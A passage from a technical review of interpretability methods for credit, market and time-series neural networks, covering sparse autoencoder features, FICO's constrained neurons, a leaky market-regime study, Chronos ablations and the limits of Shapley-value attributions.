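Many items have no rule. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), an earlier paper on the same model, lists rules for 33 of the 64 items on Adult. Some items never activate, but others affect predictions without having a rule. On Adult, a higher threshold raised the average coverage but left fewer active items with a rule.

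The 33 rules also overlap heavily. Nine items share the rule "capital gain above 70,654.5", and four more have capital-gain rules that pick out almost the same 152 or 153 people. Another eight describe unmarried people with slightly different limits on age and education. To find the effect of a large capital gain, an analyst would have to add up the contributions of many items, some of which might cancel out. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge the redundancy and suggest pruning.

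### Do dictionary items respond as their labels suggest?

Elhadri and colleagues assume that each dictionary item has a single meaning. Researchers hope the same is true of the features in sparse autoencoders for language models, but even there the evidence is mixed.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features activate on new text that resembles their known examples. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

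People who didn't know where the passages came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the item indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitation doesn't explain these failures. Most items still passed the test, but Tian and colleagues excluded rare items and those that depend on longer passages, so the results may be too favourable.

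A label such as "harmful requests" can be too broad, because the item fails to respond to many harmful requests. XNNTab's rules have the opposite problem of being too narrow, since the item also responds strongly to many rows outside the rule.

Rare items seem to be less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether items in autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 stayed active when a text was reworded. In a larger autoencoder that also allowed more items to be active at once, the average score for rare items fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while common items stayed above 0.95.

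The causes are less clear. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference, but that allowing 128 active items instead of 32 cut the sensitivity of rare ones by 14.8 percentage points. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more items were active. They studied mostly common items and used new passages instead of paraphrases, which may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues suggest that rare items are crowded out because only a fixed number can be active. That explanation can't apply directly to XNNTab, which has no such limit.

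An item can also have a good label without being a feature of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

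XNNTab needs a similar control. Some applicants would score high on any random mixture of h1 and h2, and a program could probably find a rule that covers part of that group. If rules for random mixtures had similar coverage, the rules for the dictionary items would not be evidence that the autoencoder had found real features. Elhadri and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Limiting each neuron to two columns

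FICO's method, "interpretable latent features", makes the neurons simpler in the first place. The fullest description is a patent the company filed in 2018, Zoldi and Rahman (2021), *System and Method for Generating Explainable Latent Features of Machine Learning Models*.

Training starts with an ordinary network, then adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

cost = prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

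λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so small weights fall to about zero while large ones lose little. A neuron that still uses more than two columns is "complex". FICO trains a new penalised network to reproduce that neuron's activation from the same columns. FICO repeats this until every neuron connected directly to the columns uses at most two.

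The slides *Deep But Explainable* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2019) give a mortgage example that starts with six columns and three neurons. One neuron depends only on the percentage of credit accounts that were never overdue. Another combines the number of debts of $500 or more sent to collection with the total mortgage balance. The third uses four columns, so FICO replaces it in two rounds with simpler neurons. One of these uses the percentage of accounts never overdue and the number that were ever 60 days overdue.

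In the loan network, h1 uses three columns, while h2 already meets the limit. But h2 still has no name, so the limit can make a neuron simple without making it possible to name.

*Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (Nalborski, 2025) describes FICO's method of writing a phrase for each state a neuron can be in. Each column's contribution counts as low, middling or high, so a neuron with two columns has 3² = 9 states. In one example, the phrases include "Low credit age" and "High # of collections >= $500 offset by high credit age". Six columns would give 729 states, too many to write phrases for. The phrases explain why a neuron's value is high or low for one applicant, which may be more useful to a lender than a name for the neuron.

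FICO also wants no more than three or four reasons for each decision, so training favours a few strong contributions. In an example with six hidden neurons, the contributions are 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1. Ignoring signs, the three largest make up 85% of the total, and the explanation leaves out the rest.

*First-to-Saturate Principle for Consistent Explanations of Neural Networks* (Nalborski, 2024) describes an earlier, less strict FICO method. In one network, it reduces the inputs to each of the 15 hidden neurons from 144 columns to between six and eight. This makes the neurons much simpler, but one with seven columns would still have 2,187 states.

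### What the limit costs

If a model adds up functions of two columns each, the two-column limit can prevent it from representing some patterns exactly. One example is h1 = max(0, u + m − a), where a is account age. When a = 1, raising only u or only m from 0 to 1 leaves h1 at 0, but raising both increases it to 1. When a = 2, raising both leaves h1 at 0. The extra effect of raising u and m together therefore depends on account age. In the model, that extra effect must be the same at every age, so the model can approximate h1 but can't reproduce it.

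FICO partly avoids this problem by stacking neurons. Its limit applies to neurons connected directly to the columns, and later neurons can combine the outputs of those first neurons. In the mortgage example, the replacements for the third neuron feed into a node that still depends on four columns. Stacking preserves more of the original network's flexibility, but it moves part of the complexity to a later layer instead of removing it.

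FICO's accounts contain little evidence of how accurate the simplified networks are. The patent claims that the simplification causes no "perceptible loss in predictive power" but gives no figures. It also acknowledges that a simpler network can miss subtle differences between groups of borrowers. It proposes training a separate network for each group, which would leave a lender with several models to explain.

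According to the 2019 slides, a neural network in the mortgage example improved KS by about 15% over a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each answer. KS is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. The 15% figure appears beside the network before simplification, and the chart comparing the simplified network with scorecards has no numbers. For the FICO Score, the gain from using neural networks is listed as under 2%, so there was little accuracy to lose.

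FICO also tried the method on the Adult data. Its paper *Fighting Bias* reports "very similar model performance" for the ordinary and simplified networks, again without figures in the text. The simplified network dropped race and gender, which the ordinary one had used. But when FICO skewed the training data more heavily, some learned features behaved differently across groups, so simplifying the network didn't remove bias on its own.

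Zoldi (2019) reports in *Explaining "Black Box" Neural Networks* that FICO's customers already use the method in production. There appears to be no independent test of how much the method reduces accuracy. A useful test would train networks with and without the limit on the same public loan data, compare both with boosted trees, and check whether the reasons given for each decision account for most of the score.

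## Do market and forecasting models hold features with economic meaning?

The best-documented claim of economic features in a market-forecasting network failed when the same researchers added proper controls. Networks that forecast other series, such as electricity data, do seem to contain features that track simple shapes, such as a steep slope. Language models that read financial news have thousands of features with economic labels, but those features concern words, so they are a separate case.

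### A weak signal that fades

A neural network trained on market data has little to learn from, because most of the movement in share prices is unpredictable. Researchers often measure forecasts by out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains in data from after the training period. A perfect forecast scores 100%, one no better than a simple guess, such as a return of zero, scores 0%, and a worse one scores below 0%. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared many models on the monthly returns of individual US shares, and their best neural network scored about 0.40%.

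Suppose a share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At an R² of 0.40%, the part the network can predict has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.06. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time.

Daily returns are even harder to predict. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested a wide range of models on 34 years of daily data. On US shares, the boosted-tree program CatBoost scored between −0.25% and −0.03% and predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time. Yet portfolios based on its forecasts returned 42% to 47% a year before trading costs.

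This is possible because the portfolios buy the shares with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest, so only the order of the forecasts matters. Suppose a model forecasts 2% and 1% for two shares that go on to return 0.2% and 0.1%. Its squared errors are far larger than if it had forecast zero for both, but it ranks the shares correctly. The profits require trading every day, so trading costs can eliminate them. At a trading cost of 0.40%, every model in the cost tests had a negative risk-adjusted return.

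Competition helps to explain why the signal is so weak. Chicago Booth's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* describes a theoretical analysis in which traders compete for a limited set of opportunities, which disappear as they become widely known. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 variables that earlier research had linked to share returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less outside the original sample period and 58% less after publication. Chance findings in the original research can explain at most the 26% drop, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published results.

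Share returns have also become harder to predict since the mid-2000s. According to *Maximally Machine-Learnable Portfolios* (2023), nearly all of the large gains that studies report from forecasting them with machine learning come from before 2000.

AQR's *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different* contrasts markets with image recognition, where cats don't start turning into dogs once a program has learned to recognise them. A curve detector should still work next year because curves will look the same, but a market feature might track a real pattern in the 1990s and nothing useful twenty years later. A name based on the days that activate the feature most could therefore fit one period and not another.

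### Bear markets are statistical constructions

Even the concepts analysts would use to name a market feature have no single definition. Maheu, McCurdy and Song (2022) describe two common rules for dividing the past into rising (bull) and falling (bear) markets. One finds peaks and troughs using an eight-month window, then discards cycles shorter than 16 months and phases shorter than four months, unless the price changed by more than 20%. The other starts a bear market after a fall of at least 20% and a bull market after a rise of at least 20%. If an index falls by 15% over seven months between two long rises, the peak-and-trough rule can count the fall as a bear market, but the 20% rule can't.

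Such rules work only in hindsight. Statistical models can instead estimate the probability that the market is in each state today, treating the state as not directly observable. For the S&P 500 index of large US companies, *How to identify and forecast bull and bear markets?* finds that investors do better using rules to identify past states and statistical models to forecast future ones.

The label "bear market" comes from a formula, whereas a dog in a photograph is there however people label it. If a network receives the same variables as the formula, a feature that matches the label may show only that the network can reproduce the formula.

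### A perfect score for market regimes

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, describe this happening in their own research. They studied a six-layer network of a type called Mamba, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, its state. In simplified form, each step computes

new state = e^(Δ·A) × old state + Δ × B × input

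A is a negative number that stays fixed after training, while the network calculates B and the gate, Δ, from each input. A larger Δ makes the network keep less of its old state and add more of the current input. For example, if A is −1 and Δ is 0.72, the network keeps 49% of the old state.

The network took in 60 trading days of data about one of fifty large US companies and predicted the company's return over the next five days. Its 33 inputs included past returns, volatility, trading volume and measures of the wider economy. The data ran from 2004 to 2025.

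To label each day as bull, bear or sideways, the team used a hidden Markov model. This model assumes that every day belongs to one of three unobserved states, each with its own typical values and its own chances of switching to another state the next day. The team fitted it to four variables:

- the daily return of the S&P 500
- the index's volatility over 20 days
- the gap between ten-year and three-month US interest rates
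- the market's return above the risk-free rate.

They named the state with the highest average return "bull" and the one with the lowest "bear". So the concept they were looking for in the network was a name they had given to a hidden state in another model.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations, then trained a classifier to predict the regime from the autoencoders' features. In the original version of the study, the classifier had a perfect macro F1 of 1.00. The researchers also described one layer as a crisis detector and others as noise filters.

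The result passed several common checks, but these could not reveal the leakage, because on every date the label came from variables that the network also received. The score dropped when the researchers shuffled the labels, as it should, and stayed near 1.00 on later dates and in several periods of market stress.

### Why the score collapsed

Besides the overlapping inputs, the original setup had a second flaw. The network had an auxiliary task, which was to predict the regime itself:

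training cost = error in predicted return + 0.1 × error in predicted regime

The team tried five weights for the regime task, including zero, and chose 0.1 partly because it separated the regimes most cleanly inside the network. They had therefore trained and tuned the network to produce the structure they later reported finding.

In the controlled version, Roy and colleagues switched off the regime task and removed three inputs that overlapped with the label: the interest-rate gap, the market's return above the risk-free rate, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. They also used the list of companies as it stood at each date, since a present-day list would favour companies that had survived and grown. With these changes, F1 fell to 0.398.

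To find out which flaw mattered, they tested every combination of the two:

| | Overlapping inputs kept | Overlapping inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| With the regime task | 1.00 | about 0.37–0.40 |
| Without the regime task | about 0.37–0.40 | 0.398 |

The network got a perfect score only because both flaws were present. The regime task trained it to separate the regimes, but it could do so accurately only if it had the variables that defined them. When it had those variables but only had to forecast returns, it didn't keep the regimes separate. This is evidence that the network did not form regime features on its own, even when it easily could have.

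A score of 0.398 could still mean that some regime structure had survived, so the team added two more controls. They trained an autoencoder on a network with random weights to see how much of the score came from training the network. They also built an independent label from market and economic data that the network never received.

| What the classifier read | F1, original label | F1, independent label |
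|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs (logistic regression) | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Dictionary items, trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Dictionary items, untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Activations without an autoencoder | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

On the original label, the dictionary items did worse than the raw inputs and only slightly better than items from an untrained network, whose random mixtures of the inputs can still be informative. On the independent label, every method was close to chance.

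The scores on the original label are somewhat erratic. Boosted trees, for instance, scored only 0.121, so small gaps in that column mean little. The label still overlapped with the inputs, because the network kept the 20-day volatility, one of the four variables in the hidden Markov model. The low score is more convincing because this overlap should have made the regimes easier to recover.

The results from the controlled network didn't support the names given to the layers either. In its first layer, the average gate value was 0.725 in bear markets and 0.718 in bull markets. With A at −1, the network would keep 48.4% of its old state in a bear market and 48.8% in a bull market, a difference too small to call a crisis response. The differences were similarly small in the other five layers.

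Roy and colleagues also withdrew their ablation evidence. They had originally chosen the items that differed most between regimes and found that ablating bear-market items mainly affected bear markets. This test was circular because they had used the regime labels to choose the items. When they chose items by how much their activations varied, without using the labels, ablation changed the network's internal state about equally in all three regimes.

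### What the remaining features track

The controlled network had only 409 active dictionary items across all six layers. Roy and colleagues scored each one by its normalised entropy, which is 1 for an item that fires equally often in all three regimes and 0 for an item that fires in only one. They counted items above 0.70 as polysemantic and items below 0.30 as monosemantic, or having a single meaning. They found 399 polysemantic items and one monosemantic item.

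These numbers are a weaker measure of readability than the terms "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" suggest. Suppose that, after adjusting for the number of days in each regime, 50% of an item's activity is in bear markets, 30% in sideways markets and 20% in bull markets. The item clearly favours bear markets, but it scores 0.94 and counts as polysemantic. It would need about 92% of its activity in one regime to count as monosemantic.

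An item that tracked heavy trading would have one clear meaning, unlike a polysemantic neuron in an image model. Roy and colleagues would still classify it as polysemantic because it would fire in all three regimes. The near-absence of monosemantic items therefore shows that the items were not specific to one regime, but they could still have had other readable meanings.

However, the activations of the 67 to 69 active items in each layer varied along only about two independent directions, so most of the items probably carried much the same information as others.

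Some of that information had a recognisable economic meaning. Roy and colleagues compared items in the last layer with outside indicators that were not among the inputs. One item had a correlation of 0.79 with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's financial stress index. Another had correlations of 0.77 with the same index and 0.72 with official US recessions.

The simplest explanation is that these items track recent volatility, which is a valid economic meaning but was already one of the network's inputs. Some items had correlations above 0.8 with that input, and markets are usually volatile when financial stress is high. By contrast, no item had a correlation above 0.43 in absolute value with SKEW, a measure of how much investors fear extreme falls, or above 0.32 with an index of how much volatility is expected to vary.

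The correlation with recessions is also weaker evidence than the thousands of trading days suggest, because the data contain only two recessions, in 2007–2009 and 2020. When the researchers tested on the held-out 2020 recession, a classifier using the dictionary items had a balanced accuracy of 0.534 and one using the raw inputs had 0.535, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### A model that could not forecast

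The study's most important limit is that the network showed no skill at its main task, with an R² on returns of about −0.8%. CatBoost's results show that a model with a slightly negative R² can still rank shares usefully, but Roy and colleagues found no sign of skill and claim none.

The network may have lacked regime features because market forecasting models don't form them, or because this one had learned almost nothing about returns. The study can't separate these explanations, so it can't show which features a successful model contains.

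The lack of skill also makes the remaining ablation result hard to interpret. Ablating all the active items in the last layer raised the mean squared error by 0.122, about 66 times the original error of 0.00184. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen items raised it by only 0.00002. This shows that the active items affect the output, but not that they contain anything useful for forecasting. The random comparison is also weak, because most items in the dictionary never fire and removing those changes nothing.

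A more informative study would apply the same controls to a model with proven forecasting value, such as the kind of network in *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019). That network extracts patterns over time from macroeconomic data and uses them to explain share returns. Those patterns are learned summaries of the economy, so they are a natural place to look for something like a recession feature.

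Some researchers describe a market network's behaviour without interpreting its hidden features. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) studies a network that predicts the next return and the next signed volume, which counts purchases as positive and sales as negative. The researchers divided its predictions among past returns, past volumes and the rest of the history, then designed a formula to reproduce the patterns they saw. Others build economic quantities into the network, as in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025).

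### Chronos and its unlabelled features

Many series outside finance are easier to forecast, so networks trained on them may have learned more. Chronos is a foundation model for time series, trained on many different series so that it can forecast new ones. It sorts each value into one of 4,096 bins and treats the bins much as a language model treats words.

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features. Mishra then ran artificial time series with known properties, including trends, seasonal cycles and sudden shifts in level, through the model, and labeled each feature with the property that correlated best with its activation, if the correlation was high enough. Of the 49,152 features, 82.8% received no label.

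This doesn't mean that Chronos is full of features that people have no word for. Many of the unlabelled items may simply never have fired, as a comparison of three layers suggests:

| Encoder layer | Items with a label | Items active | Median harm from ablating one item | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| 23 (final) | 59.8% | 54.0% | 2.98 | 11.65 |

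In each layer, the share of dictionary features that are labelled is about the same as the share that are active. Differences in labelling between layers may therefore mostly reflect how much of each dictionary was active.

The labels are also rough. In layer 11, 1,024 items received the label "upward level shift", but fewer than ten received "downward level shift". A true change detector might respond to only one direction, but such a large imbalance suggests that some of the upward-shift items may respond to the high values that follow the shift in an artificial series, rather than to the shift itself.

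Mishra measured harm by the CRPS, which compares the full range of a forecast with the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. On average, ablating an item did the most harm in layer 11, which had a much smaller share of labelled items than the final layer. Mishra concludes that the most important layer for forecasting is not the one with the most recognisable features. This conclusion depends on a few items with very large effects, since the median harm was greatest in the final layer.

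### Did every ablation really do harm?

Mishra reports that all 392 ablations made forecasts worse and takes this as evidence that every tested feature matters. The total combines 64 ablations in each of the three layers with a second run of 200 in the final layer, so it may count some features twice.

In the larger run, the average harm was 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It would be surprising if 200 different features mattered almost equally. The measured harm is even harder to reconcile with the cumulative test, in which removing all 200 features changed the CRPS only from 3.59 to 3.58.

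Error in the autoencoder's reconstruction could explain both results. To ablate an item, the program replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out that item. The reconstruction is imperfect, so it can harm the forecast even with every item in place. If the comparison is with the untouched model, then

measured harm = harm from the reconstruction + harm from removing the item

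If the reconstruction alone added 2.37 to the score and removing any one item changed it by a few hundredths, every ablation would appear harmful by nearly the same amount, and removing more items would do little further damage. It is unclear from Mishra's description whether this happened, but the pattern fits this explanation closely.

Reconstruction error is less likely to explain the largest effects in layers 5 and 11, which were about 30 times the median for their layer, so some items there probably do matter. In layer 11, removing 64 items cumulatively raised the CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32. However, Mishra doesn't label the item whose removal did the most harm, so its importance isn't evidence for any particular label.

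These ablations used electricity data, so the features may be of little use for markets. Rahimikia and colleagues tested a large Chronos model on daily US share returns without further training, and its R² was between −46.86% and −1.37%. Chronos models they trained from scratch on financial data did much better, with portfolio results closer to CatBoost's. Those models would be a better place to look for features with economic meaning.

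### Slope and volatility

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, control for reconstruction error by comparing the forecast from each ablated reconstruction with the forecast from the intact one. Both forecasts contain the same autoencoder error, so the difference between them comes from the removed feature.

Their autoencoder is designed for networks that forecast several variables at once. It has one dictionary shared by all the variables and a small private dictionary for each. Training also penalizes changes in which dictionary items are active between neighbouring stretches of a series that look alike. They tested it mainly on PatchTST, a forecasting network that reads each series in short segments, with data from electricity transformers.

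Liu and Xie picked out four items that closely matched measurable properties of the segments. Two shared items tracked how steep a segment was, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72. Two private items tracked the volatility of their own variable, both with a correlation of 0.60. They then compared the effects of ablating such items with the effects of ablating items that fired about as often but matched the properties less well. Ablating the closely matched shared items changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much across three datasets. For private items, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others.

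Liu and Xie's study is better evidence for named features than the Chronos study, because it tests labelled items against a fair comparison. But they chose the items for their high correlations, so we can infer little from them about the rest of the dictionary. A steepness feature also describes the shape of a line without identifying its cause. In a market model, it could respond in the same way to a price rise caused by a takeover bid and one caused by a cut in interest rates.

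Autoencoders that reconstructed their input more accurately did not always have more recognisable features. On one dataset, TSAE had the smallest reconstruction error of five methods and JumpReLU had the largest, but JumpReLU's features had an average correlation of 0.75 with measurable properties, compared with 0.57 for TSAE's. In *TimeSAE* (2026), which applies another autoencoder to time-series models, a larger dictionary improved explanations up to a point and then made them worse, probably by adding redundant or noisy features.

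Results are more encouraging in medicine. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on networks that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from 48 hours of intensive-care data. Each learned feature specifies which measurements are involved and when. Four clinicians judged the features plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale, which usually runs from 1 to 5.

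Their method had two advantages that a market model would lack. Doctors already group measurements by organ system, and training encouraged each item to draw on measurements from a single system. Kidney failure also looks the same after doctors learn to recognise it, whereas a trading opportunity can vanish once traders spot it. Even so, plausibility is a weak test, because an item can look sensible to a doctor while the network uses it for something else.

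### Language models that read financial text

Much of the research on the internals of financial models concerns language models. Golgoon and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-2 Small prompts about possible violations of fair-lending law. They found three attention heads that contributed to the correct answer and two that worked against it. This helps explain how the model handles a question about lending, but not how a credit model uses income or missed payments.

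Features in language models are easier to name because people can read the text that activates them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a study from the bank Barclays, describes the usual method. Another AI model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "references to London".

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, started with 46 economic topics as labels, including monetary policy and risk aversion, and had a language model write texts about each. They then assigned features in Google's Gemma 2 model to the topics whose texts activated those features most strongly and selectively. This labeled 7,278 of 131,072 features.

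They checked the labels by steering: they repeated the same neutral request for three economic concepts while strengthening the features for one topic at a time. Strengthening the derivatives features led the model to produce words such as "option" and "straddle", while the corporate governance features led to "board" and "succession". Changing the features changed the output in the expected way, which supports the labels better than a correlation would.

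In another test, Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose between two projects with equal risk but different values. Strengthening a risk-aversion feature left the choice unchanged, as it should. Telling the model to be increasingly risk-averse eventually made it choose the lower-value project. The feature therefore had a more specific effect than the instruction, at least for this decision.

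The labelled features also helped to predict share returns from company news. Chen and colleagues measured the resulting portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its volatility. Portfolios using all 7,278 features had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for portfolios using the ordinary activations of the language model, Gemma 2. Portfolios using only the 50 most predictive features had a ratio of 3.84. Gemma 2 may have learned during training about some events that came after the news, which could inflate all three figures.

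Even so, the economic meaning was already in the input. A journalist had written that a company was in debt or that a central bank had cut interest rates, and the feature detected the topic. A network given only prices and volumes would have to infer such events from their effects, and these results don't show that it does.

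## What does feature attribution explain, and when does it mislead?

Feature attribution lets a lender explain a prediction without knowing what any neuron in the network detects. It divides the prediction among the input columns, which already have names, so it works just as well for boosted trees. The most widely used methods rely on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It measures how much each column contributed to the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. People often use it to answer other questions, such as what an applicant should change, and it can give badly wrong answers to those.

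### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games in which players can form teams. In a prediction, the players are the columns, and a coalition is a set of columns with known values. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the model's output when the columns in S have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. With n columns, the Shapley value of column i is

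φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of columns in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible column orders in which exactly the columns in S come before column i. The second is what column i adds to the columns in S. The Shapley value is therefore column i's average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the columns.

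The loan network gives the applicant (2, 1, −1) log-odds of 0.5, compared with −2 for the average applicant (0, 0, 0). To divide the rise of 2.5 among utilisation (u), missed payments (m) and account age (a), the method needs the network's output for all eight coalitions:

| Columns revealed | Input (u, m, a) | h1 | h2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| u | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
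| m | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| a | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| u and m | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| u and a | (2, 0, −1) | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| m and a | (0, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| all three | (2, 1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Three columns can be added in six possible orders. Utilisation adds 1.5 if missed payments come before it and 2 if they don't, and each case occurs in three orders, so its average is 1.75. Missed payments add 0.5 if they come before utilisation and nothing if they come after, for an average of 0.25. Account age adds 0.5 in every order. The three attributions add up to 2.5.

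### SHAP and its fast version for trees

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods called SHAP on this rule. They considered explanations that write a prediction as a sum with one term per column, and asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the terms add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a column that is absent from the input gets no credit.
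- Consistency: if a model changes so that a column adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution doesn't fall.

Only the Shapley value has all three. But the proof takes v(S) as given, so someone must first define the model's output when some columns are unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different definitions give very different attributions, and argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification. The loan example uses the version they recommend, Baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown columns from one fixed reference row.

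Computing time is another difficulty. The number of coalitions doubles with each column, so 20 columns have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits a sum to the results by weighted regression. A coalition of s columns gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size s) × s × (n − s) ]

With 20 columns, a coalition of one column has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they come closest to showing a single column's effect on its own or when added after all the others.

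Tree models don't need this approximation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time. Its best-known version sends all the coalitions down a tree together, counting how many of each size take each branch, instead of running the tree once per coalition. For a boosted model, it adds up the attributions from each tree. To describe the whole model, analysts usually average the absolute attributions over many rows.

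### Other ways to measure a column's importance

Several older or simpler methods answer related questions:

| Method | What it does | Result for (2, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become | none, since it describes the whole dataset |
| Partial dependence | gives every row the same value in one column, averages the predictions, and repeats for other values | none, since it describes the whole dataset |
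| Gradient | measures how fast the output changes as each column increases slightly | u: 1, m: 0, a: −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference row, then multiplies it by the change in the column | u: 2, m: 0, a: 0.5 |
| Shapley value | averages a column's contribution over all orders | u: 1.75, m: 0.25, a: 0.5 |

Averages over a dataset can hide differences between applicants. Suppose a dataset contains only the applicant (2, 1, −1) and the average applicant. Changing m from 0 to 1 for both raises the average log-odds from −0.75 to −0.5. Partial dependence therefore shows risk rising with missed payments, even though only the average applicant's log-odds rise.

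### Equal attributions, different models

For the applicant (2, 1, −1), the score doesn't respond to missed payments at all as m goes from 0 to 2. Each increase in h1 comes with an equal decrease in h2, and the two cancel. Here is a linear model that behaves differently:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.875u + 0.25m − 0.5a

The linear model gives the average applicant −2 and this applicant 0.5, as the network does. The attributions are also the same, because each column in a linear model contributes its weight times its distance from the reference value: 0.875 × 2 = 1.75, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and −0.5 × −1 = 0.5.

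| m | h1 | h2 | Network's log-odds | Linear model's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

An applicant who learns that missed payments added 0.25 to the score will probably conclude that fewer missed payments would have helped. This is true for the linear model but not for the network. The attribution is still correctly calculated, because missed payments do raise the network's score for someone with average utilisation, and the Shapley value averages over such cases. But a lender can't use the three numbers to work out which model produced them or to learn anything about h1 and h2.

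### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data. It is linear if it treats each column separately whenever the model is a sum of one-column functions.

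The argument is simplest with one column. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(r), where x is the applicant's value and r is the reference value. Many functions have the same values at x and r, but some rise at x while others fall. They all get the same attribution, so it can't show whether increasing the applicant's value would raise the score. Linearity extends the argument to sums of several one-column functions, and a moderately large neural network can represent the functions needed.

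Formally, suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near x. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case rate of correct answers when one description is true, and specificity is the worst-case rate when the other is true. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might not apply to networks trained on real data. They used five tables, including one on credit approval, and trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 test rows per network, they varied one column at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output, and which columns had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost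 every case. The gradient and two other local methods, including LIME, did much better on some tables but also failed on many.

These results are a strong reason not to use attributions for "what if" questions. They don't show that Shapley values fail to measure contributions relative to a reference, which is what the formula defines. As exceptions, Bilodeau and colleagues note that all these methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model and that the gradient is reliable for very small changes.

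Their practical answer is to query the model directly. A lender can find out whether fewer missed payments would help an applicant by changing that value and running the model again. Searching many columns takes more runs. They calculate that, for a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten columns and detect an effect of more than 1% on the output from a 5% change in the inputs over 90% of the time. A boosted-tree model can do that many runs in seconds, but a large tabular foundation model would need more computing.

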